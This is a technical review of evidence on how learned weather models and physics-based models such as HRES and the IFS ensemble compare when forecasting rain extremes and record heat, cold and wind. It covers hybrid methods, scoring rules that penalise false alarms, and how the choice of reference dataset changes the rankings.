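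Refining the learned model's grid from 6 km to 2 km did not reduce this RMSE. Delle Monache (2026) reports in *West-WRF Physics and AI* that the two versions also had similar FSS values, and that the physics-based West-WRF was better for heavy rain. One reason may be that CW3E had trained the learned models on only eight of the 43 years in its regional reanalysis, so they may still improve.

CW3E has also built a 408-member ensemble by running each of eight 6 km learned models from 51 starting states. In preliminary results for two winters, its CRPS was about the same as the West-WRF ensemble's, but its spread was too small. It did better than physics-based ensembles in six extreme rain events, but that sample is too small and selective to show how it would perform in general.

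### Generative downscaling

Downscaling adds detail to a coarse forecast without replacing the model that made it. Developers train a network on pairs of coarse and fine maps for the same time. A generative network, such as a diffusion model, can make an ensemble of fine maps that all fit the same coarse forecast.

If a 31 km cell averages 5 mm of rain, the network might put 60 mm in one of the twelve 9 km cells inside it and leave the others dry. When the rain falls from moist air rising over a mountain, the network can learn which slope usually gets it. For a scattered thunderstorm, several cells may be equally likely, so each sample should put the rain somewhere different. If the coarse forecast puts the whole weather system in the wrong place, the finer forecast will too, unless the network also learns to correct such errors.

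The studies that Messori and colleagues review mostly favour downscaling, but their baselines are weak for local rain:

| Learned system | Result | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km diffusion model with Pangu-Weather | Beat the GFS in several extreme rain events | Global baseline, selected events, no test of the ensemble's probabilities |
| FuXi with a diffusion model for fine detail | Beat HRES on two scores for extreme rain, wind and temperature | Global test, with no regional fine-grid model |
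| FuXi rainfall refined to 1 km | Beat HRES over China | HRES cells are about 81 times larger in area, and both underestimated the most intense rain |

Two more baselines would make these tests much more informative. Comparison with a kilometre-scale physics-based model would show whether the generated detail is as good as simulated detail. Comparison with HRES, downscaled in the same way, would show whether the gain came from the learned forecast or only from the added detail. This second comparison is practical, since Messori and colleagues also describe a generative network that turns HRES rainfall over East Africa into an improved ensemble.

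### Spectral nudging

In a hybrid, a physics-based model still produces the local weather, but a learned model can steer the large scales. Spectral nudging does this during the forecast. The learned model runs first, and the physics-based model then drifts gently towards its large-scale winds and temperatures:

dx/dt = P(x) + L(m − x)/τ

Here x is the state of the physics-based model, P(x) is the change its equations give, and m is the learned forecast. L is a filter that keeps only long waves, and τ sets how quickly the two states converge. Suppose their large-scale temperatures differ by 2 °C and τ is 12 hours. A nine-minute time step then corrects the temperature by 0.025 °C. If nothing else changed the difference, it would fall to about 0.7 °C after 12 hours. Because L removes short waves from the correction, the physics-based model can still form its own fronts and showers.

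Messori and colleagues report that nudging Canada's global model, GEM, towards GraphCast improved its skill and kept its fine detail. In China, a similar system combined FuXi's better large-scale circulation and rainfall patterns with the more realistic rainfall intensity of the national weather service's global model. Nudging also keeps all the physics-based model's variables, including those the learned model doesn't forecast. It doesn't save computing, because the physics-based model still has to run, but Shipway and colleagues consider the extra computing for the learned model relatively small.

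Both physics-based models in these examples are global, so the results show that nudging can improve their forecasts, but not that the nudged forecasts can match those of a 3 km regional model for local rain.

### Learned boundaries and the North China floods

A learned model can also supply a regional physics-based model with data on the weather entering its area. These boundary data normally come from a global physics-based forecast. A study of the July 2023 floods in North China, which Messori and colleagues review, compared the two sources using the regional model WRF. With boundary data from the GFS, a global physics-based model, WRF gave useful forecasts up to 3 days ahead of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall. Using data from the learned model Pangu-Weather extended this to 8.5 days. The study judged usefulness by the threat score, the number of correctly forecast cases divided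 by all cases that were either forecast or observed.

WRF produced the local rain in both sets of forecasts, so the gain came from the large-scale information. However, the GFS is a weaker baseline than the IFS, and a WRF run with IFS boundaries would have been a fairer comparison. Learned models typically lead by less than a day in upper-air scores. The gain of 5.5 days probably reflects how badly the GFS handled this flood, so forecasters shouldn't expect the same gain for others.

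### Correcting physics-based forecasts with machine learning

Another hybrid runs the physics-based forecast unchanged, then corrects its output. Messori and colleagues cite a network that reduced the rainfall RMSE of a high-resolution WRF model by 13–16%, with the best results for extreme events. Over complex terrain during the Beijing 2022 Winter Olympics, machine learning cut HRES's temperature errors by 48% and its wind speed errors by 29%.

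The baseline in these tests is the uncorrected forecast, and at mountain stations a simple elevation or bias correction may remove much of its error. To show what machine learning adds, evaluators need to compare it with a standard statistical correction that uses the same past measurements.

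## Scoring forecasts of extremes without rewarding false alarms

Heatwaves and gales are so rare that they barely affect a model's average error. Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred would give these events more weight, but it would also favour models that forecast extremes too often.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town has 100 summer days, five at 36 °C and the rest at 28 °C. A careful forecaster predicts 36 °C on three of the hot days and two of the cooler days, and 28 °C on the rest. Another forecaster predicts 36 °C every day.

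| Forecaster | RMSE on the five hot days | RMSE on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5.1 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Always 36 °C | 0 °C | 7.8 °C |

The useless forecast gets a perfect score if only the hot days count, because its 95 false alarms fall on the other days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting one becomes a good strategy.

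The same thing happens with less absurd forecasts. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and made a third of the variance predictable. They then compared three forecasts:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The predictable part (best possible) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
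| The predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Even the best possible forecast underpredicts the highest outcomes on average, because these are partly luck. When the outcome is 2, the best forecasts average 0.67, and when it is 3 they average 1.0, so the shortfall grows with the severity of the event. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Beyond the record* that growing underprediction of more extreme events does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate. This effect is weaker when the weather is highly predictable, so it should matter less at day 1 than at day 10.

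Damping a forecast lowers its overall RMSE but makes it look worse on selected extremes. Suppose a forecast has realistic variability and a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Shrinking its departures from normal to 80% of their original size cuts its overall RMSE by 5%, but raises its RMSE by 39% on days when the weather is three standard deviations above normal, even though the damped forecast contains the same information.

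Real forecasts show a similar effect. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the mean of the IFS ensemble on observed heat records in 2022. HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower RMSE. Both forecasts come from the IFS, so much of the gap probably comes from averaging the ensemble, although HRES also had a finer grid at the time.

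Selecting days by forecast as well as outcome does not solve the problem. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, only when at least one forecasts 20 mm or more. If B's developers can see A's forecast first, they can raise their own to 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A. If the agency selects by A's forecasts alone, A's developers can cap them at 19.9 mm to avoid the comparison. Selection can distort the results even if nobody cheats, because a model that frequently forecasts extremes can benefit anyway.

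### Miss rate, false alarm ratio and frequency bias

The simplest way to include false alarms is to count them. Let H be the number of hits (extremes that a model forecast and that occurred), M the number of misses and F the number of false alarms. Then

miss rate = M / (H + M)

false alarm ratio = F / (H + F)

frequency bias = (H + F) / (H + M)

The careful forecaster in the example has three hits, two misses and two false alarms. The miss rate and the false alarm ratio are both 40%, and the frequency bias is 1. The forecaster who always predicts heat has a miss rate of zero, a false alarm ratio of 95% and a frequency bias of 20. A frequency bias of 1 means that the number of extremes forecast equals the number observed, but the forecasts may still fall on the wrong days.

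The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* defines the rate as the share of non-events that were falsely forecast as events. When events are rare, this rate can be low even if many warnings are wrong. For the careful forecaster it is 2 out of 95, or about 2%, although 40% of the warnings were wrong.

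These counts don't measure the size of errors. A forecast 0.1 °C below a record is a miss, just like one 10 °C below it.

### Scores that emphasise extremes

Let x be the forecast, y the outcome and t the threshold for an extreme. The outcome-weighted squared error is the average of (x − y)² over the cases with y above t. Its expected value is lowest when x is the average outcome given that an extreme occurs. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by predicting an extreme, however unlikely one is, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

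Taggart's alternative, the threshold-weighted squared error, averages over all cases:

| Case | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Hit | (x − y)² |
| Miss | (y − t)² |
| False alarm | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| No extreme forecast or observed | 0 |

With a threshold of 35 °C, a forecast of 33 °C on a day that reaches 37 °C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 37 °C on a day that reaches 33 °C gets 12, although both are off by 4 °C. When the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold, the score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss.

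Taggart's interpretation of the score in terms of decisions explains the difference. In this interpretation, users act when the forecast exceeds their own limit, and their limits are spread evenly above 35 °C. Those who choose wrongly lose an amount proportional to the distance between their limit and the outcome. In both cases, the users with limits between 35 and 37 °C choose wrongly. Their limits are on average 1 °C from an outcome of 37 °C, but 3 °C from an outcome of 33 °C.

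The threshold-weighted CRPS extends the idea to probability forecasts, and Loveday and Hertneky used it for extreme rain. If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, the score is

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The calculation is simple for an ensemble: raise every member and the outcome to at least t, then compute the ordinary CRPS. If three members forecast 33, 34 and 38 °C, they become 35, 35 and 38 °C. The score is 1.0 °C if the temperature reaches 37 °C, and 0.33 °C if it stays anywhere below 35 °C, because one member gave a false alarm. For a single forecast, misses and false alarms of the same size above the threshold cost the same.

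To see what each score rewards, suppose a day has a 20% chance of reaching 37 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 31 °C:

| Forecast | Outcome-weighted squared error | Expected threshold-weighted squared error | Expected threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | 36 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 37 °C | 0 | 16 | 1.60 |
| 20% chance of 37 °C, 80% chance of 31 °C | – | – | 0.32 |

Only the threshold-weighted CRPS rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecast of 37 °C would score better than one of 31 °C on threshold-weighted squared error only if the chance of 37 °C were above 83%, which makes that score a poor guide for someone who would want to know about a 20% risk.

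In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the best possible forecast first again, at 0.018, and the exaggerated one last, at 0.575. But always forecasting the climatological distribution scored almost as well as the best forecast, at 0.019, so evaluators may need many cases to detect real differences. The score also cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so evaluators should report the ordinary CRPS too.

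### Recalibrating before scoring extremes

In a study of forecasts for 2020, Biegert and colleagues combined the threshold-weighted CRPS with the recalibration used in the potential CRPS. They subtracted the threshold from each forecast and outcome, recalibrated the results and scored only the part above zero. Subtracting first let them use a different record as the threshold for each month.

Like the ordinary potential CRPS, the threshold-weighted version ignores steady biases. A model that is always too cool might never forecast record heat, but a forecaster who knew that its warmest forecasts often preceded records could still use it to warn people.

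This potential can be hard to realise for record-breaking weather, because the recalibration builds its probabilities from the outcomes it was fitted to. If a forecaster fitted it only to the years that define the records, it would give every new record a probability of zero, and all models would get the same score. Studies avoid this by recalibrating on the outcomes being scored, which an operational forecaster does not yet have.

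### One set of forecasts, different winners

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of score matters. It compares HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using 708 start times in 2022 and lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All four models start from the same analyses, which also serve as the truth. The forecasts are on a 0.25° grid and cover temperature near the ground and wind speed over land, excluding Antarctica. A record is a value beyond anything in ERA5 for 1979–2017 at that grid point in that calendar month.

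Over all cases, HRES was marginally the most accurate at day 1 by both mean squared error and potential CRPS. At longer lead times, Aurora was best for temperature. For wind, Aurora had the lowest potential CRPS after day 1, and GraphCast had the lowest squared error beyond a week. The rankings for records changed much more:

| Score for records | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | HRES generally best at every lead time, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
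| Threshold-weighted squared error | Aurora generally best; HRES considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | HRES best at short lead times; Aurora best for heat at day 10; Aurora and GraphCast ahead of HRES for cold at medium and long lead times |

An earlier study led by Zhongwei Zhang, who also co-wrote the new one, concluded that physics-based models forecast records better. The new study reproduces that result only with the outcome-weighted score, the type the earlier study used.

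The counts for heat explain the disagreement. The study reports rates, which convert as follows into numbers per 1,000 observed records:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 | 50% | 0.37 |

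HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but gave nearly nine times as many false alarms. When Aurora forecast a heat record, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 35% for HRES. These figures combine all five lead times and count each grid point separately, so one heatwave can account for many records.

False alarms accounted for 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error for heat, and misses for 6.5%. HRES had about twice as many false alarms as misses, so the average false alarm added roughly six times as much to the score as the average miss. For Aurora, misses accounted for 58% of the error and false alarms for 19%.

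HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records, with frequency biases of 0.95 and 0.99. But it missed 62% of the wind records, and 62% of its wind-record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora had far fewer false alarms for wind but missed 90% of the records.

HRES's advantage for heat in the main results depends on the restriction to land as well as on the score. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat fell from 1.52 to 0.36, so it went from forecasting too many records to too few. Aurora then had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat at every lead time. HRES kept its advantage in outcome-weighted error for cold and wind.

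Scoring against the analyses probably favours HRES slightly. The study's confidence intervals also treat nearby places and successive forecasts as independent, so small differences may not be significant.

### Discrimination and miscalibration

Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted squared error to find out whether the models differed in what they could predict or only in how often and how strongly they forecast extremes. The split is

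average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

The calculation has three steps:

1. Score a forecast that always gives the average outcome. This is the uncertainty.
2. Replace each real forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, without ever giving a higher forecast a lower value. The improvement over step 1 is the discrimination.
3. Score the original forecasts. The amount by which they are worse than the corrected ones is the miscalibration.

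For example, suppose temperatures have a variance of 9, and a model is 2 °C too warm on average, with a random error of 1 °C. Its ordinary mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Subtracting 2 °C from each forecast would reduce this to 1. The discrimination is therefore 9 − 1 = 8 and the miscalibration is 5 − 1 = 4, which gives 9 − 8 + 4 = 5.

All four models had similar discrimination for records, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. They differed much more in miscalibration. HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time until it far exceeded that of the learned models, while Aurora's was generally the smallest at longer lead times.

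This does not necessarily mean that HRES simulates extremes badly. The score counts a forecast as calibrated if the outcomes that follow it average the forecast value. That standard suits a conditional mean but not a forecast of one possible course of the weather. If a perfect physics-based model's ten-day forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, the outcome would average only 6 °C above normal when the model forecast 10 °C above normal. The score would count the difference as miscalibration, even though the model would forecast records exactly as often as they occur. The correlation falls with lead time, so this kind of miscalibration grows. It probably explains part of the rise for HRES, though HRES also forecast too many heat records over land.

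### When misses matter more than false alarms

For every 1,000 heat records over land, HRES had 263 more hits and 878 more false alarms than Aurora, or about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra hit. Someone who would accept five false alarms to avoid one miss should prefer HRES's raw forecasts, while someone who would accept only two should prefer Aurora's. The threshold-weighted squared error ranks Aurora higher for both users. The outcome-weighted error would rank HRES higher even if each extra hit brought 100 false alarms.

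Users can also change when they act, for example by issuing a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within 1 °C of the record. This would catch more records but cause more false alarms. A more useful comparison would lower Aurora's warning threshold until both models gave the same number of false alarms, then count the records each one misses. Because the models had similar discrimination, much of HRES's advantage in hits would probably disappear.

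A probability forecast makes this adjustment easier. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) gives a rule for users who can assign penalties to misses and false alarms. If the penalty is 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm, they should warn when the probability exceeds 30%. The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated for extremes.

Even a sound score for probability forecasts can hide where a model's advantage comes from. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble on heat records over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 20.8% better than the IFS ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS on the observed records alone was 3.1% worse. About 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it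 matters less to a user whose main concern is missing a heatwave.

Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore split the score into contributions from cases with and without an extreme. The result was the opposite for cold far beyond the previous record, where WeatherNext 2 led overall because it scored better on the extremes that occurred. Its threshold-weighted CRPS in those cases averaged 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble.

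## Extreme and record-breaking heat, cold and wind: what the tests found

Learned models forecast ordinary extremes well, but researchers disagree about how well they forecast records, partly because they have compared different kinds of forecast against different references. Several decades of training data include many ordinary heatwaves, but a record temperature is higher than any before at that place and time of year, so a model may have to extrapolate beyond those data to forecast it.

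### Extremes within the range of the training data

Messori and colleagues conclude that learned models mostly forecast temperature extremes better than physics-based ones, though their advantage is smaller than on average scores. GraphCast, for example, had higher precision and recall than HRES for extreme heat and cold at most lead times. Precision is the share of forecast extremes that occurred, and recall is the share of actual extremes that the model forecast.

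The advantage depends on place and lead time. In a 2024 test, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were about as accurate as HRES overall on temperature and wind extremes. The two learned models had smaller errors than HRES in the first days but larger errors after five to seven days. They also did better in the tropics and worse at high latitudes, possibly because training weights each grid point by its area, so errors near the poles count for little. The test scored only cases in which an extreme occurred, which favours models that forecast extremes often, so a near tie was a good result for the learned models.

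Results for single events are less consistent. For the Texas freeze of February 2021, Aurora matched the GFS one day ahead but was clearly worse by day 7. Another study of the same freeze found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times.

In a June 2026 study, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated each model and then scored its forecasts of values above the local 99th percentile. The forecasts covered pressure, temperature, wind and rain at lead times of one to ten days. FuXi had the best score in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. For wind, each model was best in many places.

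### HRES against single learned forecasts on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) started the dispute. The study tested forecasts over land for 2018 and 2020. A record was again a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up only about 0.1% of all cases, and a single heatwave can produce thousands of them.

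Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and Pangu-Weather was also more accurate than HRES for wind. For record-breaking events, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues infer that learned models have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme values in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit.

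RMSE on observed records ignores false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it should not be the only measure. They ran two checks that take the forecasts into account:

- They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their standard deviation and recorded the precision and recall at each shift. This allows for a model that is merely too cautious. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall.
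- They scored only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES was again more accurate.

The precision and recall test is the stronger of the two, but it checked HRES against records in HRES-fc0 and GraphCast against records in ERA5. The other check leaves out every case in which only HRES forecast a record, so it omits many of HRES's false alarms. In the later study that Zhang co-wrote, HRES had more than three times as many false alarms for heat as GraphCast.

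The ranking also held in 2018, at other times of day, and when Zhang and colleagues defined records over a moving 31-day window instead of a calendar month. It still held when they scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, HRES-fc0, so differences in reference cannot explain the whole result.

### Does growing underprediction show a cap?

Damping alone can produce errors that grow with the size of the record. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution, a forecast has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, and its departures from normal are s times as variable as the real ones. When the temperature is y degrees above normal, the forecast falls short on average by

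(1 − sρ) y

With a correlation of 0.95, a full-strength forecast (s = 1) falls short of the observed departure from normal by 5% on average, and a forecast damped to minimise RMSE (s = 0.95) falls short by almost 10%. When the temperature is 12 °C above normal, the average shortfalls are 0.6 and 1.2 °C. At 16 °C above normal, they are 0.8 and 1.6 °C. The damped forecast's shortfall grows in proportion to the departure, even though nothing caps the forecast's values.

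Damping probably does not explain all of HRES's advantage. It should matter little at short lead times, when forecasts are most certain, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage was largest then. HRES's close relationship with HRES-fc0 may account for some of this, as may the learned models' loss of local detail. The result is also consistent with the learned models having real difficulty with unfamiliar weather.

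The training periods weaken the inference about extrapolation. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 was trained on ERA5 up to 2019, two years beyond the period that defined the records. Developers had fine-tuned the operational version on HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021, which includes the test year. This overlap should have helped GraphCast, which makes HRES's lead more impressive. But if a model underpredicts values that were in its training data, the cause can hardly be a lack of exposure to them.

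### Information about records after recalibration

In a June 2026 study, Biegert and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with forecasts for the same year. They recalibrated GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES and checked all four against ERA5. They defined records using ERA5 data for 1979–2019, GraphCast's training period. GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time, including records for pressure and daily rainfall.

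The two results are compatible if GraphCast distinguishes well between days with a high and a low risk of a record but makes its hottest forecasts too cool. Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall test should have allowed for much of this cool bias, so the different references are a likely reason for the remaining conflict.

GraphCast's advantage also depends on how the models are compared. The June study used a 1.5° grid and covered the whole globe. When Biegert, Zhang and their co-authors later compared operational versions over land on a 0.25° grid, HRES had the better recalibrated score at short lead times. The coarser grid removes some of the local detail that HRES forecasts well, so the June result is more relevant to regional heat than to a record in one valley.

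### Learned ensembles on record heat

Ensembles avoid the problem of comparing a conditional mean with one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, for temperatures over land in 2022. All three started from ECMWF's operational data, and HRES-fc0 served as the truth. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble corrected with EMOS, which was fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour.

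| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Observed records for each one forecast | Records above every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The third column adds up the forecast probabilities, so a value of 1 means the ensemble forecast the right number of records overall. The raw IFS ensemble forecast too few records. After correction, it missed no more records than the learned ensembles, but it forecast too many, so its Brier score improved less.

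WeatherNext 2's advantage over the raw IFS ensemble hardly changed with the severity of the heat. Its Brier score was 23% better for temperatures above the 90th percentile and 24% better for record heat. If the model couldn't forecast temperatures beyond past extremes, its advantage should have shrunk as the threshold rose. Both learned ensembles scored better than the IFS ensemble at every lead time tested, though for temperatures above the 99th percentile the gain fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

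During the heatwave of July 2022, London's midday temperature on the 19th was higher than any IFS ensemble member had forecast 36 or 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the learned ensembles' early forecasts were too hot, and later forecasts corrected this as the day approached.

WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat extremes by 31–32% in Asia but by only 9–12% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where WeatherGen's gain for records was almost zero. One year contains few independent heatwaves in each region, so these regional differences may not hold in other years.

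The IFS ensemble in this test was also the 2022 version, from before ECMWF halved its grid spacing. The test does not test extrapolation alone, because WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, four years beyond the period that defined the records. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models extrapolate poorly, but claim that any such weakness did not make the probability forecasts of record heat worse than the IFS's.

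### Beyond the record

A temperature 0.1 °C above the old record hardly tests whether a model can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore raised the threshold above the record in steps of one standard deviation of the monthly extreme from year to year. If a place has a July record of 38 °C, and its hottest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C between years, the threshold two steps up is 41 °C.

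They compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and three smaller learned ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast. The test covered land in 2022 on a 1.5° grid, with ERA5 as the truth. Records came from 1979–2021, a period that extends to the end of WeatherNext 2's training data and beyond that of the other three. The table gives the range of improvements over the IFS ensemble in threshold-weighted CRPS:

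| Extreme | 2 days ahead, at the record | 2 days ahead, two standard deviations beyond | 10 days ahead, at the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 9–17% |

For heat, the learned models' relative advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the previous record. We would expect the opposite if their forecasts were capped, but the evidence at the highest threshold is limited. Of 5,129 heat records, counted by grid cell and time, only 28 exceeded the previous record by more than two standard deviations, and several of those may come from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave.

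Most of the gain there came from cases in which no such heat occurred. The IFS ensemble's probabilities added up to roughly 230 cases, about eight times the 28 that occurred. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast about two-thirds of the observed number, and the other two models forecast more than twice the observed number. On the 28 cases, every learned model except U-Cast did worse than the IFS ensemble, even by the threshold-weighted score. These models would help a user who wants fewer false warnings of unprecedented heat, but the test does not show that they predict such heat better when it occurs.

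The excess in the IFS forecasts may come partly from the study's thresholds, which are based on ERA5's climate. The newer IFS has a different climate, so in some places its forecasts can cross the thresholds without being unusual for the IFS. Wessel and colleagues, who used HRES-fc0 as the truth and a finer grid, found that the IFS ensemble forecast too few heat records. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that the mismatch in climate may explain part of the growing advantage for heat.

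The evidence for extreme cold is better. For forecasts made two days ahead, there were 203 cases at two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four learned models had smaller errors on the cases that occurred. About 86% of GenCast-mini's improvement came from those cases.

In two-day forecasts of wind at the record threshold, three of the learned ensembles were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. ArchesWeatherGen stayed better than the IFS ensemble at all lead times and at every threshold up to two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage at high thresholds and long lead times, and were about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble at day 10. WeatherNext 2 also forecast more than five times as many of these extreme winds as occurred. The 1.5° grid averages away gusts and local peaks, so even the favourable results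 are of little use for judging wind damage at a particular place.

### When ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagree about records

Suppose the record for a grid cell is 35.0 °C. On one afternoon ERA5 gives 35.3 °C, HRES-fc0 gives 34.8 °C, and a model forecasts 35.2 °C. The forecast is a hit against ERA5 and a false alarm against HRES-fc0, although the two references differ by only 0.5 °C. Such differences barely affect an average score, but they can change most of the events in a study of records:

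| Test | Records in ERA5 | Records in HRES-fc0 | Records in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2022, 0.25° grid (Wessel and colleagues) | 622,799 | 795,818 | 317,268 |
| Heat, 2020, 1.5° grid (Van Velthoven and colleagues) | 7,754 | 4,102 | 2,548 |
| Cold, 2020, 1.5° grid (Van Velthoven and colleagues) | 1,084 | 1,214 | 565 |
| Wind, 2020, 1.5° grid (Van Velthoven and colleagues) | 2,676 | 5,096 | 1,902 |

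In the 2022 test, only about half of ERA5's heat records were also records in HRES-fc0. Values from both datasets had to exceed limits taken from ERA5, because HRES-fc0 has no comparably long archive. A steady difference between the datasets therefore has the same effect as raising or lowering the threshold for HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 comes from a newer IFS version on a finer grid, so it contains hot and cold spots in mountains that ERA5 smooths out. Over tropical land, its monthly maximum temperatures are typically lower than ERA5's. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

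Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the single forecasts for 2020 to see how much this mattered. They kept the same ERA5 records and the same two-day forecasts, and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors:

| Model | Heat: RMSE against ERA5 | Heat: RMSE against HRES-fc0 | Wind: RMSE against ERA5 | Wind: RMSE against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
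| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For record heat, HRES ranks last of the four when measured against ERA5 and first when measured against HRES-fc0. Cold records show the same reversal. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured HRES against HRES-fc0 and the learned models against ERA5. In this table, that method would compare 0.87 °C for HRES with 1.42 °C for GraphCast and put HRES clearly ahead. If both were measured against ERA5, GraphCast would be ahead by a similar margin.

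The ranking of GraphCast and HRES also reverses with the reference dataset when cases are selected by forecast records instead of observed ones. In the 1,716 cases where both models forecast record heat, GraphCast's RMSE was lower than HRES's against ERA5 (1.07 compared with 1.31 °C) but higher against HRES-fc0 (1.09 compared with 0.90 °C). Zhang and colleagues' similar check used HRES-fc0, the reference that favours HRES.

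HRES's advantage on observed wind records is more robust. It had the lowest RMSE at lead times of two, five and ten days, regardless of which dataset was used to define the records and which to measure the errors. However, this score does not account for false alarms. When errors were measured against ERA5, the learned models did better than HRES in cases where both they and HRES forecast a wind record.

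Learned ensembles also tend to score better when the dataset they trained on is used as the truth. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record heat when Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, they kept a lead in the Brier score for forecasts valid at 12:00 UTC but lost it for those valid at 00:00. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS ensemble when ERA5 was the truth but came last when HRES-fc0 was. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, which also used HRES-fc0, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 generally scored worse than the IFS ensemble at the heat record, although most of them scored better than it at higher thresholds.

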